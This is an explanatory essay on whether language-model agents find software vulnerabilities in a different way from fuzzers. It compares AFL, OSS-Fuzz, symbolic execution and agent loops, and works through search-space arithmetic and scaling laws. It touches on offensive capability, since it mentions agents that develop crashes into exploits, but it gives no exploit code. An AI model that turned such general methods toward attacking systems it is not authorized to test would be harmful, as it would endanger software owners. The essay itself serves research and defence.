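# AI-driven cyber offence and fuzzing: a difference in kind or a difference in compute?

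## How fuzzers and language-model agents look for flaws

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a program called a fuzzer runs the software on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Security researchers have used it since about 1990 to find flaws that attackers could exploit, and fuzzers now run every day on much of the open-source code that the internet depends on. In the 2020s, language-model agents began to search for flaws too. An agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read source code, run programs and act on the results. By 2026, agents were finding serious flaws in software that fuzzers had tested for years. Some specialists regard the agent as another way to steer an automated search, which would mean that its success comes from better guidance and more computing power. Others hold that it does something fuzzers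 never did.

### Flaws, exploits and the equipment for finding them

A photo viewer reads an image's width and height from the start of the picture file, uses them to reserve a block of memory, and then copies the picture in. If the programmer forgot to check the stated size against the amount of picture data that follows, a file that states a small size but contains a large picture will make the viewer write past the end of the block, over whatever is stored next to it. Programmers call this a buffer overflow.

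The missing comparison is a vulnerability, or flaw, meaning a mistake in software that an attacker could use to make the software do something its owner did not allow. An exploit is a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities. Here, an exploit would be a picture file whose extra bytes land in the right place to make the viewer carry out the attacker's instructions. Godefroid (2020) makes the same distinction in *Fuzzing* and adds that such errors typically show up only in corner cases that are hard to find. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not know about when someone finds it.

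An overflow may overwrite something unimportant and leave the viewer to display the picture as usual, so a tester watching only for crashes would miss it. Testers therefore build a sanitizer into the program, an automatic check that reports violations such as illegal memory accesses as they happen.

Fuzzers also need a harness, the code that connects the fuzzer to the part of the program under test. To test a photo viewer, for example, someone writes a short function that passes each generated file directly to the picture decoder, because opening files through the menus would be too slow. Harnesses must be written by hand for each project, and many never are. Fuzzing can't find flaws in code that no harness reaches, however long it runs. Google reported in August 2023 that OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, reached only about 30% of a project's code on average, and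 that adding harnesses was the most effective way to reach more.

### Fuzzing as a genetic algorithm

Fuzzing began by accident. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) recount how rain on a telephone line added stray characters to the commands one of them was typing from home, and how those characters crashed standard programs. Barton Miller assigned the problem to a graduate class at the University of Wisconsin-Madison in the autumn of 1988, and the study appeared in a journal in December 1990. The three researchers tested 88 utility programs on seven versions of UNIX, using a generator of random characters that they named fuzz. On the six versions they tested at length, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. They likened the procedure to "a random walk through the state space" of a program, meaning that it moves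 at random among the conditions the program can be in.

Random characters work less well against software that expects an elaborate format, because the program rejects them at its first check. Godefroid describes two remedies. The tester can change a tiny part of a valid file, such as one byte in a thousand, or write down the format's grammar and generate files that obey it. Neither remedy uses information about what happened inside the program on earlier tries. Coverage-guided fuzzing added that information, which turned a random search into an evolutionary one.

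The best-known tool of this type is Michal Zalewski's AFL. Google's *american fuzzy lop* documentation describes it as a brute-force fuzzer coupled with an "instrumentation-guided genetic algorithm". A genetic algorithm varies a population of candidates and keeps those that score best. AFL's population is a queue of input files, which starts with only the user's samples. The fuzzer takes a file from the queue, trims it to the smallest size that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and makes new files from it. At first it works through small changes in order, such as flipping bits, adding and subtracting small integers, and inserting values that often cause trouble, like the largest number a variable can hold. Later it applies random changes in combination, and it also splices part of one stored file to part of another. It then runs the program on each new file.

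An input's fitness depends on the new code coverage it produces. A modified compiler plants a marker at every branch point in the program. During a run, the markers record each edge (a passage from one block of code to another) and roughly how often the run took it. According to *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, from AFL's successor project AFL++, the fuzzer adds an offspring to the queue if that offspring takes an edge that no earlier input took or moves the count for a known edge into a new range, and otherwise discards it. The fuzzer saves crashing inputs in a separate folder for a person to examine.

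This differs from a greedier genetic algorithm in two ways. New files join the old ones instead of replacing them, so the fuzzer can explore several incompatible features of a format in parallel. The fuzzer also breeds mainly from a favoured subset of small files that run quickly and together cover every edge seen so far, so fitness depends on speed and size as well as coverage.

Zalewski demonstrated the algorithm in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He started AFL with a text file containing only the word "hello" and had it feed variations of the file to a program that expects a JPEG image. The program rejected the original file because its first byte was wrong. It also rejected an early variation with the right first byte, but by a slightly different route through its code, so AFL kept that file and made further variations from it, which eventually included one with the right second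 byte. After several hundred generations and several hundred million runs, AFL had produced a valid picture, blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall, although nothing in the fuzzer referred to images. This took about six hours on an eight-core machine.

The whitepaper includes a comparison on GNU patch, a standard utility, that indicates how much of this is due to the scoring. The starting file exercised 163 edges. Mutation without feedback raised that to 265, while mutation with AFL's rule for keeping offspring raised it to 2,597 over a comparable number of cycles.

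AFL's mutations are "nominally blind", as the whitepaper puts it, and only its choice of which inputs to mutate is informed by earlier results. AFL therefore needs partly correct inputs to produce new coverage, and in some code they don't. Zalewski gave the example of a check that compares a whole password in one operation. A guess with half the letters right takes the same path as a guess with none, and he thought such a check might stop the fuzzer altogether. Coverage is also only a proxy for finding flaws. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a small web-server function that a fuzzer had executed 1,910 times without incident. The function divides by a quantity that becomes zero for exactly one value of a field the sender controls. Because the fuzzer had already covered every line of the function, its scoring rule did not reward trying other values.

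Google took the technique to a much larger scale in December 2016 with OSS-Fuzz, which offered continuous fuzzing to a selection of core open-source projects (*Announcing OSS-Fuzz*, 2016). By January 2025 the service had fuzzed 1,288 projects, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025). Volunteers supply the harnesses and the instructions for building their software. OSS-Fuzz rebuilds each project regularly, fuzzes it at least once a day, typically for around ten minutes, and automatically reports any crashes. Each report stays private for 90 days or until the developers fix the bug. By May 2025 the service had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, according to Google's project page, *OSS-Fuzz*. The leading fuzzers of 2025, AFL++ and libFuzzer, were still coverage-guided.

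### Search that uses the meaning of code

AFL responds to the path a run takes through the code but makes almost no use of what that code means. Symbolic execution tools have used that meaning since the 1970s. *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) describes a system, begun at IBM in 1973, that runs a program on symbols instead of actual numbers. Where a branch could go either way depending on the input, the system follows both branches and, for each, adds the condition for taking it to a list called the path condition. Later tools pass this list to a constraint solver, which finds an input that satisfies every condition and so sends the program down the chosen path. In Godefroid's example, a function adds 3 to its input and fails if the result is 13. A random 32-bit number has about one chance in four billion of triggering the failure, while a symbolic executor solves x +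 3 = 13 and tries 10. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) makes the same argument with a program whose password check has a hidden bypass that only a very specific input triggers.

Microsoft put the idea into production with a tool named SAGE. According to Godefroid, it found roughly a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing turned up during the development of Windows 7, and because engineers usually ran it last, every other method had already missed them. Symbolic execution takes a lot of computation, however. Loops and nested branches can multiply the number of paths without limit, and solvers have trouble with floating-point arithmetic, text strings and calls into outside code, as *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026) notes. Even so, automated search was exploiting the semantics of programs decades before language models, though only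 in a narrow sense. A symbolic executor works out what each statement does to each value, but it doesn't represent the fact that a certain number is the width of a picture, or that a careful programmer would have checked it.

### The agent loop

The fullest public account of an agent doing this work is *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers put the software and its source code in a container with no internet connection and prompt the model to look for a vulnerability. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test that hypothesis, using a debugger or extra logging if needed. It revises and repeats until it either reports that it found nothing or writes a report with a demonstration and the steps to reproduce it.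 Many copies work in parallel, each on a different source file, starting with the files the model has rated most likely to contain something interesting. A final copy reviews the reports and sets aside those that are correct but trivial.

The loop depends heavily on a check from outside the model. For memory errors, a sanitizer provides one by detecting whether the illegal access happens, regardless of how persuasive the model's report is. Before the work on Mythos Preview, the team had sent 112 bugs from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the makers of Firefox, and every one proved genuine. In 2025, by contrast, people often asked a chatbot for the bugs in a file and forwarded the answer without running anything, and open-source developers received a flood of worthless reports. A sanitizer can't detect flaws that cause no memory error, such as a web shop showing one customer another customer's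 orders. Carlini and colleagues present mostly memory errors, and one reason they give is that these are easy to verify.

An agent works in roughly the same loop as AFL, proposing a candidate, running it and using the result to propose the next. AFL's candidates are files, whereas an agent starts with a claim about the code, e.g. that nothing compares a picture's declared size with its data, and derives a test file from it. AFL's feedback is a record of edges and crashes, while an agent can have the program print whatever a human programmer might want to see. The agent's approach is slower, because it must read and write many tokens, the units in which a language model handles text, before it runs a test. Fuzzers often execute hundreds or thousands of test cases per second.

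Mathias Payer, a software-security researcher, extended the comparison in April 2026. In *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, he divided a typical agent workflow into four stages and matched each to an established technique.

| Stage | What the agent does | Established technique |
|---|---|---|
| Seeding reports | Goes through the source code and lists suspected flaws | Code review (static analysis) |
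| Reaching the location | Infers a path to the suspect code and checks it by running the program | Path synthesis (symbolic execution) |
| Triggering the flaw | Varies an input that already reaches the code until the program crashes | Seed mutation (fuzzing) |
| Exploitation | Develops the crash into an attack that gets past the system's defences | Exploit writing |

Payer sees automation as the agent's main advantage, since all four stages used to require a lot of manual analysis. His mapping is persuasive about the purpose of each stage but weaker about how the stage is carried out. A symbolic executor derives its input from the conditions in the code, and the answer is correct within the limits of its solver. The agent guesses a path and then tests the guess, which is presumably why Payer compares it to a "poor man's symbolic execution engine". The guess may be wrong, but the agent can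 also get through code on which a solver would get stuck.

### Another heuristic, or a qualitative difference

One position is that an agent is another search heuristic, a rule of thumb for deciding what to try next. Fuzzing began without one, then adopted coverage as a guide and borrowed constraint solving from symbolic execution. On this view, a language model is the next guide. Early practice fits this description. In Google's 2023 experiments, the model wrote harnesses and a conventional fuzzer searched for the flaws. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes agents that build, run and interpret traditional tools, and concludes that they are still bound by those tools' limits. CSET also notes that most vulnerabilities found each year are variants of known patterns, which a model can learn from its training data. Even Carlini and colleagues use the phrase "Like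 any search process" when they explain why nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed.

The opposing phrase, "qualitative difference", comes from the same article by Carlini and colleagues. They describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that fuzzers and human reviewers had gone over many times, and write that the miss points to the qualitative difference that advanced language models provide. Anthropic sells the model and has an interest in the stronger description. There is still a substantive case for it, because CSET's argument about borrowed limits applies to an agent that drives a fuzzer, while the agent in the FFmpeg case could suspect a flaw directly from the source code.

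The two camps could agree on all of these facts and still disagree, because "search" is broad enough to cover a human expert who reads code, suspects a line and writes a test. Showing that an agent searches is therefore weak evidence that it differs from a fuzzer only in compute. Finding one flaw that fuzzers missed is only slightly better evidence of a difference in kind, because fuzzers leave so much code unreached. Settling the dispute requires criteria that a result could fail to meet.

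### Three tests of a difference in kind

Reach is the set of flaws that a method can find with a feasible amount of compute. An agent differs in kind from a fuzzer if its reach includes flaws outside the fuzzer's. The definition limits compute because a generator of random files would eventually produce any given file. A fair trial must give both methods the same software, access and sanitizer. Otherwise a missing harness will look like a limit of fuzzing. The trial should also check whether the fuzzer finds flaws that the agent misses.

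Fuzzers and agents can be compared by how the number of flaws they find grows with compute. Let F(c) be the number of distinct flaws that a fuzzer finds with compute c, and A(c) the number that an agent finds. If the agent is in effect a fuzzer with a better guide, it makes k times as many useful attempts per unit of compute, for some constant k, and A(c) = F(kc). If no single value of k fits, i.e. if the agent's advantage grows or shrinks as compute increases, the curves have different shapes and the agent is not just a more efficient fuzzer. The two are awkward to compare because fuzzing budgets are measured in executions or processor-hours and agent budgets in tokens. Money is the obvious common unit, though prices change.

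Earlier techniques seem to have passed both tests already. In the GNU patch comparison, blind mutation went from 205 edges after a single round to only 265 after a long run, while coverage guidance reached ten times as many. The comparison counted edges, not flaws, but it suggests that coverage guidance changed the shape of the curve. Symbolic execution clearly extended reach when it solved for the one number in four billion. Most practitioners still call all of these techniques fuzzing. An agent that passes either test by a similar margin would be as different from AFL as AFL is from Miller's random characters, and whether to call that a difference in kind depends partly on where one draws the line.

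The remaining test is range of tasks, meaning whether the agent does work that a fuzzer does not do on any budget. A fuzzer finds an input that makes a program crash. People have traditionally chosen the code to test, written the harness, explained the crash, judged its severity and fixed the mistake. According to AFL's documentation, some crashes take a lot of debugging and code analysis to evaluate. Language models have taken over parts of this work. In Google's 2023 trial, model-written harnesses raised the share of lines tested in one small library, tinyxml2, from 38% to 69% without help from the team. The result of this test depends on which tools the agent is compared with. An agent that writes exploits does something a fuzzer alone does not, but it may not be new compared with all earlier automated tools. In 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge,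 a contest for systems that found, exploited and repaired vulnerabilities automatically. According to Godefroid, the top finalists all relied on some form of fuzzing with symbolic execution.

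## What the size of the search space implies

Probability theory gives a first estimate of how hard a flaw is for a fuzzer to find. The outcome space of a search is the set of all inputs, or sequences of actions, that it could try. Suppose a fraction p of that space reveals a certain flaw, and a tester draws inputs at random, with each equally likely. Every try then succeeds with probability p, so the search needs about 1/p tries on average. After 1/p tries, about 37% of searches will still have found nothing.

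These numbers grow quickly, so it helps to measure how small the target is in bits, as log2(1/p). A target of one input in 1,024 is 10 bits small, and one in about a million is 20 bits small. Each additional bit doubles the expected work. Doubling the number of machines therefore lets a blind search reach a target only one bit smaller in the same time, and using a million machines instead of one gains about 20 bits.

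Some flaws are easy to hit because many different inputs trigger them. In the photo viewer that uses a picture's stated size without checking it, any file with more data than it declares will cause the overflow, so a fuzzer that starts from valid pictures has many ways to succeed. Finding any flaw is also easier than finding a particular one. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues from the theory of computation that the supply of undiscovered flaws is effectively unlimited. If so, a fuzzer can keep finding new flaws for years without coming close to a specific one.

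### A fault behind a single value

A program may fail only when one 32-bit field of its input holds one exact value, as in Godefroid's example of the function that adds 3 to its input. The field has about 4.3 billion possible values. At 10,000 tries a second, a blind search makes that many tries in about five days, which a patient tester could accept. For a 64-bit field, the same search would take about 58 million years, or 58 years on a million machines.

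If the program compares the value one byte at a time and the fuzzer can observe how many bytes matched, the fuzzer needs about 256 tries to get the first byte right, because a byte has 256 possible values. It keeps that byte and spends about 256 tries on the next. A searcher that can read the source code may simply find the value there.

| Searcher | 32-bit value | 64-bit value |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4.3 billion tries (5 days) | 18 quintillion tries (58 million years) |
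| Rewarded for each correct byte | 1,024 tries (0.1 seconds) | 2,048 tries (0.2 seconds) |
| Has read the value in the source | 1 try, plus the reading | 1 try, plus the reading |

The space is the same size for all three searchers, so how hard the flaw is to find depends on both the space and what the searcher knows about it. To match n bytes, blind search takes 256^n tries, while search with byte-by-byte feedback takes 256n. Feedback therefore reduces the number of tries by a factor of about four million at four bytes and nine quadrillion at eight.

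The middle row slightly understates the number of tries, because it assumes that the fuzzer knows which bytes to change. A fuzzer that alters one random byte of a 1,000-byte file must also pick the right position, so it needs about a million tries to match the 32-bit value, which still takes less than two minutes.

Real programs usually compare all the bytes of a number in one operation, as in Zalewski's password check. *Program State Abstraction for Feedback-Driven Fuzz Testing using Likely Invariants* (2020) calls such comparisons roadblocks and lists the ways around them. A fuzzer can track the progress of the comparison and reward partial matches, which restores the middle row of the table. It can also pass the branch to a symbolic executor, or record the values that the program compares and copy them into the input.

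Copying the expected value into the input takes surprisingly little computation. According to *Improving AFL++ CmpLog* (2022), the fuzzer RedQueen exploits the fact that many of these checks compare a fixed value directly with bytes from the input. CmpLog, a component of AFL++, uses the same idea. It first replaces input bytes with random ones, which are easier to recognise in a comparison. The fuzzer has no representation of what the value means, but it can use the value almost as well as someone who found it in the source code.

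Checksums are harder for a fuzzer to satisfy. A checksum is a number that a program computes from the rest of a file to detect corruption, so the correct value changes whenever the fuzzer changes anything else in the file. Testers get past it by writing a mutator for that format or by removing the check from the program under test. Both require someone to understand what the check is for.

Reading the source doesn't always help, however. Suppose a program stores only a cryptographic hash of a password, which is the output of a function that nobody knows how to run backwards. A reader of the source knows what the program will compare but still can't work out an input that matches. If the password is long and random, an agent has no practical advantage over a fuzzer.

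### When reading costs more than guessing

The single try in the bottom row doesn't count the compute an agent uses to read and reason about the code. Assume, for illustration, that this equals an hour of fuzzing on one machine. At 10,000 tries a second, an hour allows 36 million tries, enough for a target about 25 bits small. Blind fuzzing would then take less compute than the agent for flaws easier than that, and more for harder ones.

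If the agent's guess is right only one time in a hundred, the break-even point moves by less than 7 bits, to about 32. A hundredfold change in price or reliability therefore changes which method is cheaper for flaws near the break-even point, but not for a 64-bit condition. In a talk on the efficiency of testing, Bohme (2023) described a general form of this trade-off, a probabilistic bound on how long a more careful tester can spend on each input before plain random testing overtakes it.

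Large search spaces have often worked in the fuzzer's favour. Isosceles' *Robots Dream of Root Shells* (2024) argued that fuzzing had been "winning the methodology wars" because real code bases are huge and their parts interact, which defeats sophisticated program analysis and leaves random mutation with feedback as the practical choice. The post named the small context windows of 2024 (the amount of text a model could take in at once) as an obstacle to language models doing better. A large space makes blind guessing hopeless for some flaws, and careful analysis of a large program takes a lot of work, but these two kinds of size need not go together, since a fifty-line program can contain a 64-bit check.

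### Optimization power and its critics

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed measuring, in bits, the power of anything that steers towards a goal, whether a mind, an algorithm or natural selection. His essay *Optimization* explains the calculation. Optimization power is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of all possible outcomes to those at least as preferred as the one achieved. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such measures, someone who achieves the second-best of eight outcomes scores two bits.

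Every searcher that triggers the 32-bit fault scores 32 bits, whether it takes five days or one try, so the measure can't distinguish an agent from a fuzzer once both have succeeded. A reader commenting on *Optimization* objected at the time that if the measure ignores evaluations, time and resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's longer essay on the measure, wrote that the score seemed to depend mainly on the size of the problem space.

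Yudkowsky had already suggested, as a partial answer, dividing optimization power by the resources used and calling the result intelligence. If tries are the only resource, the reader of the source achieves 32 bits per try, the searcher with byte-by-byte feedback 1/32 of a bit, and the blind searcher about seven billionths of a bit. This ranking is sensible, but an agent uses most of its compute on tokens, and counting the compute it uses for reading could change the order.

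The other objection is that the target's size depends on which outcomes are counted. The target in the example is 32 bits small when measured against all 32-bit values, but less than 8 bits small if the program's source contains 200 constants and the searcher tries only those. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* handles this by assuming a default distribution, the probabilities of the outcomes if nobody tries to influence them. A commenter replied that "figuring out the “default” distribution is the entire problem, basically". The same commenter imagined two buttons, one producing the best possible world and the other a taco. The first scores far more bits, although pressing it is no harder. Similarly, copying a 64-bit value that a programmer has left in the source takes no more skill than copying a 32-bit one.

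An older definition of intelligence depends partly on what the observer knows. Lenat and Feigenbaum, whom Yudkowsky quotes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, define it as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in a search space that looks immense to observers. By this definition, an agent that triggers the 64-bit fault looks intelligent to someone who expects blind guessing, but much less impressive to someone who has noticed the constant in the code.

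### What no free lunch rules out

The best-known theorem about search seems at first to deny that any method could have a general advantage. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider algorithms that choose each new input from the record of inputs already tried and the scores those inputs received. A problem, in their sense, is a function f that assigns a score to every input in a finite space. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ and any number of tries m, they prove that

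Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where d is the sequence of scores that an algorithm obtains in m distinct tries and the sum runs over every possible function f. Averaged over all problems, then, every algorithm does exactly as well as random search. Even an algorithm that always moves downhill finds high points as well, on average, as one that climbs.

If four programs accept the same four inputs and each crashes on a different one, any order of testing finds the crash after 2.5 tries on average. A tester who starts with zero because programmers often mishandle it gains nothing, since zero is no more likely than any other input to crash these programs.

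Real programs are not like this collection. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms tie if and only if the set of problems is closed under permutation and every problem in it is equally likely. Closure under permutation means that shuffling any problem's scores among the inputs gives another problem in the set. Shuffling a picture decoder's responses would give a program that accepts and rejects files without any pattern, and nobody writes such programs.

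Igel and Toussaint also note that very few of the possible sets of problems are closed under permutation. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, considers this a weak argument, because the problems people care about are not drawn at random from all possible sets. He is more persuaded by the computer scientist Ingo Wegener's observation that real problems have short descriptions and structure, which most shuffled ones lack.

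The theorem does little to support either side. It doesn't imply that an agent that excels at finding one class of real flaws must do badly at another because, as McDermott points out, the offsetting failures may all fall on problems that nobody wants to solve. It also doesn't show that software's structure will make agents do better than fuzzers. Wolpert and Macready stress that structure justifies a particular algorithm only if someone knows that structure and uses it to choose the algorithm.

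McDermott partly disagrees with them about how this happens. He argues that general-purpose algorithms already fit the problems of interest because, over many years, researchers have kept the ones that worked and dropped the others. He quotes another researcher's remark that "Hammers contain information about the distribution of nail-driving problems". AFL's short list of numbers that often cause trouble is information of this sort. A language model has absorbed far more of it from the code and bug reports in its training data, but so far this is a difference in amount.

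The theorem is less relevant still because it counts distinct tries and ignores running time, so it can't show which method finds more flaws for the same money. It also covers only black-box search, in which the algorithm sees scores but not the function that produces them. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, an optimization method that rules out whole groups of candidates by using the cost structure of partial solutions.

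The theorem covers AFL if one treats its coverage record as the score, but it doesn't cover an agent that reads source code. This is a clear formal difference between the two, though the theorem doesn't cover symbolic execution either.

Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what programs do, and Spring applies it to the search for vulnerabilities. A language model is itself a program, so no agent can determine for every program whether any flaws remain.

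### Bug finding as a game

The calculations so far treat a search as a series of inputs, which suits a fuzzer better than an agent. In 2026 the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo framed bug finding as a game-like search. An agent's moves include opening a file, adding a line of logging and running a test, and for memory errors, a sanitizer's report can count as a win.

The number of possible sequences multiplies with each move, just as the number of possible inputs multiplies with each byte. If 20 actions look plausible at each of 10 steps, and only one sequence leads to the flaw, the player is searching for one sequence in about 10 trillion, or roughly 43 bits. Judgement that reliably narrows each choice to two leaves only 1,024 sequences. Even without judgement, a player who learns after every move whether it was right needs at most 200 tries. As with the 32-bit value, either knowledge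 or feedback can make an impractical search short.

Thinking of the search as a game helps to describe agents but doesn't settle what sort of thing they are, because chess programs have won through fast brute-force search as well as through learned judgement. The comparison is also imperfect. The rules of chess determine every legal move, but nobody can list all the hypotheses a researcher might form about a program. Chess players also have well-tested ways to judge an unfinished game, whereas a half-finished bug hunt may give no sign of whether it will succeed.

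### Better guesses, or a gap that compute cannot close

The argument for a difference in degree begins with the fact that any search can be described as sampling from a probability distribution. A blind fuzzer gives every input the same chance. AFL favours inputs close to those that reached new code, and a language model favours inputs based on its reading of the code. If each try has probability q of finding a failing input, the search takes about 1/q tries. Its advantage over blind search, where that probability is p, is log2(q/p) bits. On this account, the language model improves the distribution and leaves the rest of the search unchanged.

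*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, a 2026 essay, gives reasons to expect the distribution to be very good. Before a frontier model is given the code to examine, it already encodes the documented classes of bug and many connections between parts of well-known software. The essay describes vulnerability research as matching code against those classes and then working out whether an attacker can reach and exploit the flaw. It calls these "implicit search problems", the kind of problem language models are best at.

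This description is too broad because, like the word "search", it fits every method, even that of a programmer who remembers planting the fault. The argument also takes the distribution as given, though producing it may take most of the effort. Drawing more samples from AFL's distribution won't turn it into the one that someone who has read the code would use.

The degree view becomes testable if it assumes a constant k for the agent's advantage per unit of compute. No such constant fits the worked example, where the reader's advantage over blind search, ignoring the compute used for reading, is about 4 billion for the 32-bit value and 18 quintillion for the 64-bit one. A single k could still fit the record well enough if most real flaws were about equally hard to hit.

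The case for a difference in kind rests on the same growth. Each additional byte that an input must match multiplies the number of tries blind search needs by 256, but barely affects an agent that reads the code. At 10,000 tries a second, covering a 60-bit space takes nearly 4 million machine-years, and a thousand times more machine time adds only 10 bits. Blind search therefore can't reach a fault behind an exact 128-bit value with any feasible amount of compute, while an agent may reach it in one try.

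But blind search is a weak baseline. AFL's feedback closes the exponential gap where partial matches are rewarded, CmpLog closes it in many cases where the program compares the input with a fixed value, and symbolic execution closes it where a solver can handle the conditions. If an exponential gap makes a difference in kind, the difference is between searches that use information about the program and searches that don't. Symbolic executors, many fuzzers and the agents all belong to the first group.

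Language models mark a new boundary only if there are flaws that feedback, copied values and solvers cannot find but a searcher that understands the code can. Suppose a server fails only after five particular messages in a row, each of which can take 1,000 forms. A blind search at 10,000 tries a second would need about 3,000 years to cover every sequence. Coverage feedback would offer no guidance, because no new code runs until the last message arrives, and a solver may have too many paths to follow. An agent that has worked out what the messages are for might write the sequence directly.

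We cannot work out from the theory how often real software contains such flaws. We can calculate the size of an input space, but the fraction p depends on the flaw, and nobody knows its value for an undiscovered flaw.

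## How results grow with more compute

Researchers can count what a search finds as they give it more compute. The most thorough counts for fuzzers date from 2020, and most counts for agents date from 2026. These counts are a first test of the view that an agent is a fuzzer with a better guide. If that view is right, the amount an agent finds with compute c, A(c), should equal the amount a fuzzer finds with compute kc, F(kc), where k is the same constant for every c.

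### What more machines buy a fuzzer

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, studied how two coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, would perform on more machines. They tested almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and on 25 more, each with a known vulnerability, from a suite that Google uses to evaluate fuzzers. They ran AFL for four days on six others.

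The value of extra machines depended on whether the tester wanted to find the same flaws sooner or to find new ones. Twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time. On Google's suite, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. New flaws require far more machines. Each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of further vulnerabilities, so a tester who wants to keep adding them at a steady rate must keep doubling the number of machines.

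Böhme and Falk plotted the additional vulnerabilities against the logarithm of the number of machines and fitted a straight line. The line accounted for 98.6% of the variation (R²) in one-minute campaigns and 97.3% in eight-minute ones. Most of their LibFuzzer coverage measurements fitted similar lines.

They illustrate the compute required with a thought experiment about Google, which at the time ran its fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines. Suppose Google stops finding flaws with those machines, so it uses a hundred times as many, about 2.5 million, for a month and finds and fixes five critical flaws. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer for a month on about 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, should find at most five more.

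An attacker with only twice Google's enlarged fleet should do much worse. Böhme and Falk put this attacker's chance of finding a critical flaw at about 15% or less, which looks too low. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is 15% of the way to a hundredfold increase, so it should find about 15% of the five flaws, or three quarters of a flaw on average. Under either estimate, a defender who already fuzzes heavily has little to fear from an attacker who fuzzes only somewhat more.

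### Why each new flaw costs more

The explanation that Böhme and Falk offer treats flaws like species that a biologist samples at random. Common species turn up in the first few samples, and rare ones take far longer. Let flaw i have probability p_i of showing up on any one input. The chance that n inputs all miss it is (1 − p_i)^n, so the expected number of flaws found is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

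where the sum runs over all the flaws in the program.

Suppose a program's easiest flaw shows up on one input in ten, the next on one in 100, the next on one in 1,000, and so on without end. After a million inputs, a fuzzer has almost certainly found the first five. It has a 63% chance of having found the sixth, about 10% for the seventh and 1% for the eighth, so on average it finds 5.7 flaws in total. After ten million inputs, the same chances apply to flaws ten times rarer, and the average rises to 6.7. Each tenfold increase in inputs adds about one flaw, whatever the starting point.

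| Inputs | Time at 10,000 a second | Expected flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 0.1 seconds | 2.7 |
| 1 million | 100 seconds | 5.7 |
| 1 billion | 28 hours | 8.7 |
| 1 trillion | 3.2 years | 11.7 |

The formula also explains why more machines can find the same flaws faster. Only the number of inputs matters, so 512 machines do in one minute what one machine does in 512 minutes. For a single rare flaw, doubling the number of machines nearly doubles the chance of finding it, until that chance becomes high.

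The straight line depends on how the flaws' probabilities are spread. If a program has ten flaws that each show up on one input in a million, the fuzzer finds about one of them after 100,000 inputs, six after a million and practically all ten after ten million, so the curve climbs steeply and then levels off. Böhme and Falk note that their law fails in this case, and also when only one flaw is left. In their simulations, the law appeared when they spread a thousand species' probabilities evenly over 32 successive halvings. They inferred from the straight lines in their data that real flaws' probabilities are spread in much the same way, but they did not measure those probabilities.

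A logarithmic curve therefore mainly reflects the set of targets. Any searcher will produce one when it faces problems that get steadily rarer, whether it guesses blindly or reasons.

### How far the fuzzing law holds

Böhme and Falk simulated the 512 machines by dividing every time stamp in the logs of ordinary campaigns by the number of machines. This assumes that each machine receives every useful input the others find, instantly and without overhead. In a preliminary test without such sharing, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers gained little more from working in parallel than 32 blind ones did. Real fleets should therefore do somewhat worse than the law implies.

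Some programs also departed from the line. With AFL, the number of stored inputs grew in a straight line for only three of the six programs and more slowly for the others. For Wireshark, a network traffic analyser, 64 machines covered no more of the code than eight. For libxml2, an XML parser, coverage suddenly began to rise faster. Böhme and Falk extended that run to three months and found two straight phases with different slopes, presumably because the fuzzer got past an obstacle to new code.

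Other researchers have reported that parallel fuzzing can beat the proportional speed-up that Böhme and Falk assumed. In *UniFuzz*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe a system, later renamed UltraFuzz, that distributes AFL's work from a central scheduler. They tested it on 12 programs against AFL running on one core for the same total core-hours, so 128 cores running for one hour were compared with one core running for 128 hours. Their system found on average 1.09 times as many paths through the code as AFL with four core-hours, and 1.28 times as many with 128.

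Zhou and colleagues trace this to one of AFL's rules. AFL doubles the number of mutations it makes from a file when one of them reaches a new path. If two files lead to the same new path, a single fuzzer doubles the mutations only for the first, but two fuzzers working at the same moment double them for both. On one program, the parallel system made 1,501 of these doublings and plain AFL made 544. Running in parallel therefore improves how AFL chooses files by accident, and the size of the improvement varied widely between programs. On re2, the advantage became a small disadvantage as compute grew. The comparison also counts paths, not vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show that each new vulnerability takes less compute to find.

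The results for the baseline, plain AFL, are a better reason to doubt that the logarithmic law is universal. On freetype, a library for drawing fonts, AFL found 248 more paths when its running time doubled from four hours to eight, and 1,787 more when it doubled from 64 hours to 128. Under that law, the two gains would have been about equal.

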